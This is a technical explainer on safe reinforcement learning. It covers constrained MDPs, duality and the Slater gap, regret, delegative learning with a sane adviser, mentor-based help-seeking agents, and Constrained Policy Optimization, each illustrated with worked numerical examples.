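# Safe reinforcement learning methods that do not require knowledge of the optimal policy

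## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what is its optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and faces a new state. A warehouse robot might receive a reward for each parcel it puts in the right bin, and a language model for answers that human raters prefer. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy may be random, so it is written as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts these probabilities to increase the reward.

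The behavior that earns the most reward may be unsafe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit something. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate measure of harm and a limit on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for both hard constraints and cost budgets, but much of the theory concerns budgets. With a budget, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that stay within it. Training is meant to find this policy, so nobody knows it beforehand. But many methods depend on some fact about it, such as the size of the penalty that would produce it or a cautious policy close to it.

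### Rewards, costs and budgets

One run through a task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is its return. The same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, because the policy may choose actions randomly and the surroundings may respond unpredictably, so the theory uses the average, called the expected return. Some tasks have no natural end. For these, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100.

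Harm gets the same treatment. Each action in each state carries a cost c(s,a) alongside its reward r(s,a), and a policy has an expected cost just as it has an expected return:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward, the cost, and a cost budget d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The problem is to find

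$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

With several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and its own budget.

An engineer could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the difference. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, object that no simple relation links the weight to the cost that the finished policy will incur, so tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. A budget is easier to state, and Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that a separate constraint keeps an agent from earning high reward through harmful behaviour. The constraint does not protect against harms that the designers forgot to include in the cost function.

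### The two-action example

A CMDP with one state and one step can illustrate most of what follows. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy here is a single number p, the probability of playing A. Its expected reward and expected cost both equal p, so the optimal policy sets p = 0.3.

That policy has to be random, because the only safe policy that never randomises is to play B every time, which earns nothing. Without a budget, a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With a budget, little randomness is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy using at most M more actions than a non-random one. A robot with one budget therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, even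 if it has a million states.

Constrained problems also differ from unconstrained ones in that the optimal policy of a CMDP often depends on where episodes begin, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. In an unconstrained problem, one policy can be best from every starting state. In a CMDP, how much cost the agent can incur in one state depends on how often it visits that state and how much cost it incurs elsewhere. Standard proofs that work backwards from the last step and treat the policy as optimal at each step therefore fail.

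The example also shows that a budget on expected cost is a weak guarantee. The optimal policy incurs a cost of 1 in three plays out of ten and 0 in the rest, so if A stands for a collision, the policy collides 30% of the time and still counts as safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that its constraint applies to the expected cost and that individual trajectories may exceed the limit. Zhao and colleagues survey methods with a stricter definition, which caps the cost at every step. This suits a robot holding a glass, since letting go even once is irreversible. Under a per-step cap of 0.3, only action B would be allowed. Measures of tail risk, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions as replacements for expected cost, fall between the two in strictness. One of them, conditional value at risk, averages the cost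 over the worst share of episodes. If that average could not exceed 0.3 for the worst tenth of plays, the agent could play A only 3% of the time.

### Occupancy measures

The CMDP looks harder to solve than it is, because expected reward is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and the episode ends if it turns left at the first. Always turning left earns 0, and always turning right earns 1. Averaging the two policies at each junction gives a policy that turns right half the time and earns 1/4 on average, whereas a linear function would give 1/2. There are few general guarantees for optimising such a function.

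A change of variable removes the curvature. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) records how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to 1. Expected reward is a weighted sum, J_r = Σ r(s,a)ρ(s,a)/(1 − γ), and expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The requirement that ρ come from a real policy is also linear, because it says that visits to a state must equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, after discounting. A linear objective under linear constraints is a linear programme, and efficient algorithms for solving these have existed for decades. As Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the policy can then be recovered by dividing ρ(s,a) by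 the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a in that state.

In the two-junction example, the midpoint between the two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a policy that turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second. Its expected return is exactly 1/2. In the two-action example, the programme is to maximise ρ(A) subject to ρ(A) + ρ(B) = 1 and ρ(A) ≤ 0.3.

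Learning algorithms are still needed because the linear programme requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have, and one variable for every pair of state and action. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the programme would have too many variables to solve. Practical methods adjust the policy directly, and occupancy measures are used mostly in proofs.

### The Lagrangian, strong duality and the safety gap

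Most of those methods put a price on cost. The multiplier λ is that price: how much reward one unit of cost must bring in to be worth incurring. The Lagrangian is the reward after paying for any cost above budget, or after a refund for budget left unspent:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

It is attractive in practice because, with λ fixed, maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward, so any standard algorithm will work.

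For every λ, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the reward of the optimal policy, because L adds λ times any unused budget to the reward of a policy within budget. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds, reached at the optimal multiplier, equals the optimal policy's reward. In the two-action example, L equals p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ. At λ = 0.5, the agent maximises L by always playing A, and the bound is 0.65. At λ = 2, it maximises L by never playing A, and the bound is 0.6. The lowest bound is 0.3, at λ = 1, which is the true optimum. But at this λ every policy maximises L, including the unsafe one that always plays A, so knowing the optimal multiplier is not enough to identify a safe policy.

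Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that the linear programme and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved strong duality for continuous states and actions by mixing occupancy measures. If we solve the problem for two different budgets and average the two occupancy measures, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy meets the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. A standard theorem of convex analysis then gives strong duality, provided that some policy stays strictly under the budget. In the example, the best reward rises with slope 1 until the budget reaches 1, then stays flat. The optimal multiplier is the slope at a budget of 0.3, where a small increase in the budget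 raises the best reward by the same amount.

The proviso about room to spare matters throughout the field. A strictly safe policy is one whose expected cost lies below the budget by a positive margin, and the safety gap is the largest such margin that any policy achieves. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define it, under its usual name of Slater constant, as

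$$\zeta = \max_{\pi}\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

In the two-action example the most cautious policy plays only B and costs nothing, so the safety gap is 0.3.

A wide gap keeps the optimal multiplier small. Let π̄ be a strictly safe policy with margin ξ. Its score at the optimal multiplier λ* is J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ, and strong duality says that no policy scores above J_r(π*). Rearranging gives the bound that Ding and colleagues use:

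$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, this is (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, which equals the optimal multiplier. The formula uses the optimal policy's reward, which nobody knows in advance, so Ding and colleagues also give a cruder limit with the largest possible reward in the numerator, which here is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Strong duality can fail when the transition probabilities lie somewhere in a range and the policy must be safe for the worst of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap between the original problem and its dual is positive unless the range shrinks to a point. The mixing argument doesn't apply here because the worst-case probabilities can differ between policies.

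### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Safe fine-tuning of a language model starts from a model that already writes fluently, and too much training on a reward can ruin that fluency. The usual remedy is to keep the new model near the old one, the reference policy π_ref, by penalising the distance between them. The training objective becomes J_r(π) − β·KL(π, π_ref), with or without a cost budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ding and colleagues write as Σ p log(p/q) for two distributions p and q, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy plays A and B equally often. Moving to the optimal policy of the two-action example, with A at 0.3, incurs a penalty of about 0.08β. Moving to B alone incurs about 0.69β, more than eight times as much. If the reference policy never played A, any use of A would make the penalty infinite. The penalty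 does not measure harm, so a reference policy that plays A nine times in ten pulls the trained policy towards an expected cost of 0.9, three times the budget. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy also has an explicit formula in terms of the reference policy, and several fine-tuning methods build on it.

### Safety after training and safety during training

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers two requirements that are easy to confuse. The first is that the final policy stay within budget. The second is that every policy the agent runs during training stay within budget, so that J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n, where π_n is the policy run in episode n. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey around this distinction, and Vignola and colleagues observe that many well-known CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence.

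Whether an agent must be safe during training or only afterwards depends on where it trains. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts a safe final policy as enough where an accurate simulator exists, since a simulated crash hurts nobody, but not for the many real systems that lack one. Harmful text that a language model writes inside a closed training run is closer to the simulated crash, while a robot that learns on a factory floor can cause real harm. Wendl and colleagues argue that poor reward is tolerable while an agent learns, but unsafe behaviour is not.

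Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions of the first demand. The lenient version lets the returned policy exceed the budget by a small ε, while the strict version allows no excess. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for the lenient version and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one. Halving the safety gap ζ therefore quadruples the second figure. These results do not guarantee safety in each episode during learning.

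Simulations show the difference between the two demands. In the navigation tasks of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that adjusts a multiplier as it trains violated the constraint significantly during training. The paper's own method, RL-SGF, and the older constrained policy optimisation stayed safe except in one task, where they started out unsafe but recovered much faster than the multiplier method. On one task, the multiplier method's violations gave it no lasting advantage in reward, as RL-SGF overtook it after 300 steps.

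Averages can hide this kind of failure. Liu and colleagues, like many theorists, measure violation by adding up J_c(π_n) − d over all episodes and counting the total only if it is positive. Suppose an agent in the two-action example plays A throughout three episodes and B throughout seven. The A episodes exceed the budget by 0.7 each and the B episodes fall short of it by 0.3 each, so the total is zero. A stricter measure, which counts only the excesses, gives 2.1. An algorithm can therefore guarantee low total violation and still swing between unsafe and overly cautious policies, never settling on a safe one that earns any reward.

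Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee for every episode, but it holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, and it concerns expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. It also requires the agent to have a strictly safe policy to start from. Li and colleagues note that the existence of such a policy does not by itself make learning safe, and their main algorithms take one, together with its costs, as an input.

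## What do learning algorithms use knowledge of the optimal policy for?

A safe reinforcement learning method may assume that a strictly safe policy exists, that the optimal multiplier is at most 10, or that an expert acts almost optimally. Such assumptions about the optimum matter to an engineer in different ways, depending on whether they serve as inputs, proof conditions or yardsticks. An input is something the algorithm must read to run, such as a number or a policy. A proof condition is needed to prove that the algorithm works, but does not appear in the code. A yardstick is a fact used only to judge the result.

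### Regret as a yardstick

The most common yardstick is regret, the reward that a learner loses by not following the optimal policy from the start. Over N episodes it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big).$$

Suppose an agent in the two-action example plays A with probability 0.1 for its first 100 episodes and with the optimal probability of 0.3 from then on. It loses 0.2 in each of the first 100 episodes, so its regret reaches 20 and stays there. After 1,000 episodes the average loss is 0.02 per episode and keeps falling. Theorists call regret sublinear when this average tends to zero.

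Computing the figure of 20 requires the optimal policy's reward, 0.3, but the agent can run without it because it acts only on the rewards and costs it observes. Researchers can calculate regret exactly on a small test problem by finding the optimum with a linear programme. They usually cannot do this for a large problem, but they can still compare two learners, since subtracting one regret from the other cancels J_r(π*) and leaves the difference in total reward. A theorem can also bound regret for a whole class of problems without anyone solving any of them.

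When there is a cost budget, an agent can have low regret and still exceed the budget. For example, an agent that always plays A earns 0.7 more per episode than the optimal policy, so its regret is negative, but it exceeds the budget in every episode. A regret bound for a constrained problem therefore means little without a bound on violations.

### Deleting an assumption

Removing the assumption that the optimal policy is known distinguishes the three uses of this knowledge. If the code no longer runs, the knowledge was an input. If the code runs but the theorem no longer applies, it was a proof condition. If the theorem still applies and only the final score is missing, it was a benchmark for evaluation.

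The existence of a strictly safe policy is usually a condition of the proof, not an input to the algorithm. Strong duality depends on it, but a program that adjusts a multiplier runs the same way whether or not such a policy exists. However, Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that methods which explore from a fallback policy with no violations generally need to know how far below the budget that policy stays. In the two-action example, an agent that knows that B costs 0 and that no action costs more than 1 can try an unfamiliar action with probability 0.3 and stay within budget even if that action is as harmful as possible. The margin is an input here because the agent needs it to calculate the 0.3.

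Some algorithms cap the multiplier, and the cap is an input because the code can't run without it. The code runs with any cap, but one that is too small can let the agent exceed the budget. In the two-action example, with a cap of 0.5, the agent plays A every time and uses more than three times the budget. The requirement that the cap be large enough is therefore a proof condition, and the test detects this only if we delete that requirement but keep the cap.

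Some fine-tuning methods derive their training loss from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so they need the formula to compute that loss. It is unusually easy to obtain because it follows from the training objective by calculus, without any guesses about the particular optimum.

Coverage is normally a condition of the proof, not something the program checks. A program that learns from recorded data will accept a dataset in which action A never occurs and return a policy without warning that the data left out a better one. Uniqueness of the optimum is also normally a proof condition. If the two-action example had a third action identical to A, any split of the 0.3 between the two would be optimal, and a learner could move from one split to another forever while earning the same reward. This would break a theorem that the policy converges to a single point, but not a theorem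 about its reward.

The last two cases show the limits of the test, because the code runs in both even though missing coverage can ruin a policy and a tie between equally good policies may do no harm.

### Irreversible mistakes

Most regret bounds also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of what happens without this assumption. An agent starts in a state where action *a* earns 1 and changes nothing, while action *b* moves the agent to a second state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it earns 0 forever. Another environment is identical except that *a* and *b* have swapped roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to choose its first action blindly. If it picks *a* with probability q, it enters the trap with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the other, and one of these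 is at least a half. Over T steps, its expected loss is therefore about T/2 or more in one of the two environments. Better exploration cannot prevent this, because the agent can only learn which environment it is in by trying an action that might lead to the trap.

Much of the theory avoids the problem by resetting the agent after each episode, or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach is to define regret differently. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that some definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the states the agent has reached. Under these definitions, an agent in a trap has no further regret, since no other action would earn more. Kosoy observes that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually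 enter every trap they encounter.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) allows irreversible states, such as those where a robot arm has pushed an object out of its own reach, but assumes that the states the optimal policy visits are connected to the starting states. This assumption concerns the optimal policy, which is unknown, and it excludes tasks whose best solution includes an irreversible step.

An agent that has no information about possible traps has to get it from outside. Designers can write safety rules in advance, but much of what people know about danger is hard to formalise. Kosoy instead proposes letting the agent learn from someone who already knows how to behave.

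### Delegative reinforcement learning

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action available at every step, which is to hand the choice to an adviser. The adviser then acts in the agent's place, and the agent sees both the action and its result. Kosoy requires two things of the adviser, in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so it never enters a trap.
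- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than some small ε.

An adviser who meets both conditions is "ε-sane" but can still perform badly. If no action leads to a trap, an adviser who chooses at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε, and an agent that always delegated to that adviser would do no better than chance. The agent therefore has to learn from its adviser and then outperform it.

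It starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes a possible environment together with how the adviser would behave in it. The agent divides time into intervals, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
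3. It updates its beliefs on everything it observes and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check works because a sane adviser takes only safe actions. If the adviser might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, then the action is safe under all of them, including the true one if the agent has not discarded it. The second condition makes delegation informative. Suppose the agent would choose an action based on the hypothesis it drew, but the adviser never takes that action under another hypothesis. The agent then delegates. If the adviser takes the action, the other hypothesis is refuted. If the adviser repeatedly avoids it, this is increasing evidence against the drawn hypothesis, under which the adviser should take the action more than a fraction ε of the time.

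Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), while the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and the number of delegations by a factor of 10, so the agent loses less per step and asks for help less often. Kosoy measures regret against the true optimal policy, even though the adviser may seldom follow it.

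With few actions, lowering ε from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the regret bound only about tenfold, but it makes the shortest horizon to which the bound applies 10,000 times longer. Ignoring logarithms, the bound also grows in proportion to N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about the environment produce 1,024 hypotheses, which multiplies the bound by about 30,000. Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

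This method takes an adviser as an input and cannot run without one, because the delegating action calls the adviser. The adviser's sanity is a condition of the proof. If the adviser is not sane, the program still runs and copies whatever the adviser might do, so it may follow a reckless adviser into a trap. The list of hypotheses is also an input. The agent computes an optimal policy for each hypothesis, but it never needs to be told which of those policies is the right one.

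Kosoy reached these conditions by weakening earlier ones. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the adviser knew the environment and the reward function, and the agent knew neither. The guarantee also required the adviser's most likely action to be the optimal one. Kosoy calls this a rather strong assumption in the post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. In the later setting, the agent can observe the reward, and the adviser then needs to act optimally only some of the time.

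### Does a sane adviser exist?

A person may be unable to meet even the weaker conditions. The adviser has to be sane in every state where the agent might delegate, including states that the agent's own plans created. Suppose the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates to an adviser who knows nothing about reactors. The adviser would never have got into this position alone and could easily do something disastrous. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise a related concern about human monitors. They note that we might trust a mentor not to stumble into a complicated failure, but the mentor may not recognise the sequence of actions that leads there.

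One reply is that the adviser could keep a diary of its reasoning, which the theory would treat as part of the environment. A sensible adviser would not start on a reactor without first writing or reading an explanation of how it works. An agent that restricts itself to what the adviser might do would therefore have to write the explanation first, and the adviser could read it and take over. Another reply is to lower the standard by defining traps and optimal actions according to the adviser's beliefs about the world. The agent would then do as well as the adviser could expect of any agent, though it could still fall into traps that the adviser does not know about.

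Kosoy's theorem covers neither version. The diary also helps only if the adviser can tell a good explanation from a bad one, so it seems to move the difficulty more than remove it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges in *New paper* (2019), its announcement of the work, that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions", but reports Kosoy's view that they already capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

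### Experts and supervisors

Delegation needs an adviser available at every step, whereas demonstrations can be collected once, before training. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses demonstrations when the reward function itself is uncertain. The agent knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features but does not know the weights. It assumes that the expert's return is within ε of the optimum under the true weights, where ε is now a gap in reward and not a probability, so it rules out all weights under which the expert would fall further short. It then evaluates each policy under the least favourable of the remaining weights and picks the policy that does best. The paper calls this maxmin learning.

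In their example, an expert takes the top of two routes. The top route earns 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both sets remain possible, because even under the second set the expert earns only 20 less than the best route. Imitating the expert could earn as little as 70, so the agent takes the bottom route, which earns 90 under either set.

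The algorithm takes ε as an input and compares the expert's return with the optimal return minus ε. If the designers wrongly set ε to 0, the agent would reject the second set of weights and keep only mixtures in which that set counts for at most a third. Under the worst of these mixtures, both routes earn 90, so the agent might take the top one, which would earn 70 if the second set were the true one. An engineer who does not know the optimum cannot directly measure how far the expert is from it, so a cautious choice would be a large ε, although this makes the policy more pessimistic. "Safe" in this work means robust to a badly specified reward, and there is no separate cost budget.

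A supervisor may be unsafe as well as suboptimal. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* gives the example of a learner driver with two instructors, a former racing driver who takes too many risks and a former school bus driver who is too slow. Its algorithm, SPACE, learns from either. Each update first changes the policy to increase reward, then moves it to within a certain distance of the supervisor's policy, and finally moves it to the nearest policy that meets the cost budget. The distance allowed in the second step starts small and grows whenever the last update raised the cost or lowered the reward, so a bad supervisor gradually loses influence.

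SPACE assumes almost nothing about the supervisor. In experiments, it had a tenth as many constraint violations as leading methods and earned about 40% more reward. But it is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement, and this may be far from the optimal policy. SPACE also doesn't address traps, because its budget applies to expected cost, and an agent has to incur some costs to learn what they are.

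### Mentors who need not be optimal

Kosoy's agent can approach optimal performance because its adviser sometimes acts optimally. Other theoretical work drops this assumption and only requires the agent to do about as well as its mentor. People can then measure regret by having the mentor do the task, so even evaluation doesn't require the optimal policy.

Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable set of policies that the agent considers, and that the true environment belongs to a countable set of models. Their agent takes its most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. This agent would rarely try anything new, so it defers to the mentor when the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than its own cautious plan. In the long run, the agent's policy becomes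 at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause an event of a given class that has not happened before. This protects against failures that the designers did not think to specify. However, computing the agent's beliefs is intractable in general.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for this product. Suppose an agent faces a catastrophe risk of 1/√T at each of T steps and its mentor faces none. The average regret tends to zero as T grows, but at T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the probability of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁴. The total excess risk therefore has to tend to zero, not just the average.

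"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that an algorithm that asks a mentor for help at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But both the excess risk and the rate of asking can go to zero under two conditions. First, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Second, the problem must allow local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.

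The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor took the same action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions of the mentor. Both its regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions in one dimension, but more than 500,000 in ten. The method also needs an exact measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues liken this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist.

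Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. Their agent can either follow an existing policy, which may do unlimited harm on unfamiliar inputs, or abstain and receive a reward of 0. They assume that abstaining is always safe, that the existing policy earns a positive reward on one known, familiar input, and that its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. The agent can then explore outwards from the familiar input, and its regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent has no safe way to find out whether following the policy would have been better than abstaining. The assumption that abstaining is safe is plausible for a program that declines to recommend a treatment, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

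Kosoy's agent, Cohen and Hutter's agent, and the mentored agents of Plaut and colleagues all depend on a set of hypotheses that contains the truth about the environment or the mentor. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for an algorithm with sublinear regret when there are traps and the true environment may lie outside the agent's hypotheses. The agenda lists this among the questions on which the institute knows of no prior work.

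## How can a policy be improved under a constraint one step at a time?

An agent without an adviser or a mentor can still compare a new policy with the one it is running now. Many algorithms for training robots under a cost budget work this way. They run the current policy, use the data to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies, and move to the best one that seems to fit the budget. No step requires knowing the optimal policy. But the predictions may be wrong, and a series of small improvements may end short of the optimum.

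### Predicting the effect of a small change

The predictions use the advantage A(s,a), which measures how much the expected total changes if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards, instead of following that policy throughout. Reward and cost each have their own advantage. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity for a current policy π and a new policy π′:

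$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mu_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here μ_π′ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in each state. An agent that has only run the old policy has data from μ_π, so the algorithm uses μ_π in place of μ_π′. The resulting estimate is a surrogate for the true change.

In the two-junction example, suppose that turning right at both junctions now incurs a cost of 1, and that the current policy turns right half the time at each, for an expected cost of 0.25. A new policy turns right 60% of the time at each. The surrogate adds 0.05 for the change at each junction and predicts a cost of 0.35, but the true cost is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The prediction is 0.01 too low because it relies on data from the old policy, and the new policy reaches the second junction more often. If the budget were 0.35, the new policy would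 slightly exceed it.

The error is the product of the two changes, so it shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. Going from 50% to 51% at each junction would give an error of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for going straight to 100%. This is a reason to trust the surrogate only near the current policy.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy π_k is at most δ. An earlier method for problems without constraints, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), works the same way. CPO adds the cost budget, so each update solves

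$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

For a neural network this is still too hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the gradient of the reward surrogate, b the gradient of the cost surrogate and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The subproblem is then

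$$\max_{x}\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-d+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

This optimization problem has one unknown for every parameter of the network, but its dual has only one for each cost budget and one for the trust region. Solving the dual gives a step of the form x = s·H⁻¹(g − νb), where s sets the length and ν is a multiplier on cost. Inverting H directly would take too much computation, so CPO approximates the products with H⁻¹ using conjugate gradients, an iterative method. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated surrogates satisfy the limits.

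In the two-action example, with δ = 0.01 and a start at p = 0.2, the trust region allows the first update to reach about p = 0.257. It would allow the second to reach 0.318, but the budget limits that update to 0.3, which is the optimal policy. The multiplier ν in the second subproblem is 1, the same as the optimal multiplier. CPO computes ν from scratch at every update, so it does not have to be supplied.

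If the agent starts at p = 0.5, no policy in the trust region meets the budget, so the subproblem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost most within the trust region. Two of these recovery steps bring p to about 0.43 and then 0.36. The trust region now contains policies that meet the budget, so an ordinary update takes p to 0.3.

OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the documentation for one open-source implementation, lists a cost limit, a target KL divergence and conjugate gradient settings as inputs, none of which requires knowledge of the optimal policy. The implementation's line search rejects a step that would raise the estimated cost by more than the margin left under the limit, or raise it at all if the policy already exceeds the limit. It also accepts a KL divergence of up to one and a half times the target, so a step can go somewhat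 beyond the nominal trust region.

### How far can one update exceed the budget?

Achiam and colleagues prove that if π_{k+1} solves the update exactly, its expected cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The last term bounds the error from using the old policy's states. A small change in behaviour leads the agent to different states, and these lead to others, which is why 1 − γ appears squared. ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one.

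For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the excess could be as much as

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2}\approx 140.$$

If the cost at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step would satisfy the theorem at these settings. At γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives an excess of about 1.3 against a maximum discounted cost of 10, so the theorem does restrict the policy. The guarantee is most useful for tasks with short horizons.

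Smaller steps also help, partly because ε falls as the new policy gets closer to the old one. If the policy changes by a similar amount in every state, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to δ, so a δ about 140 times smaller would bring the excess down to 1 at γ = 0.99. If ε stayed at 0.1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller.

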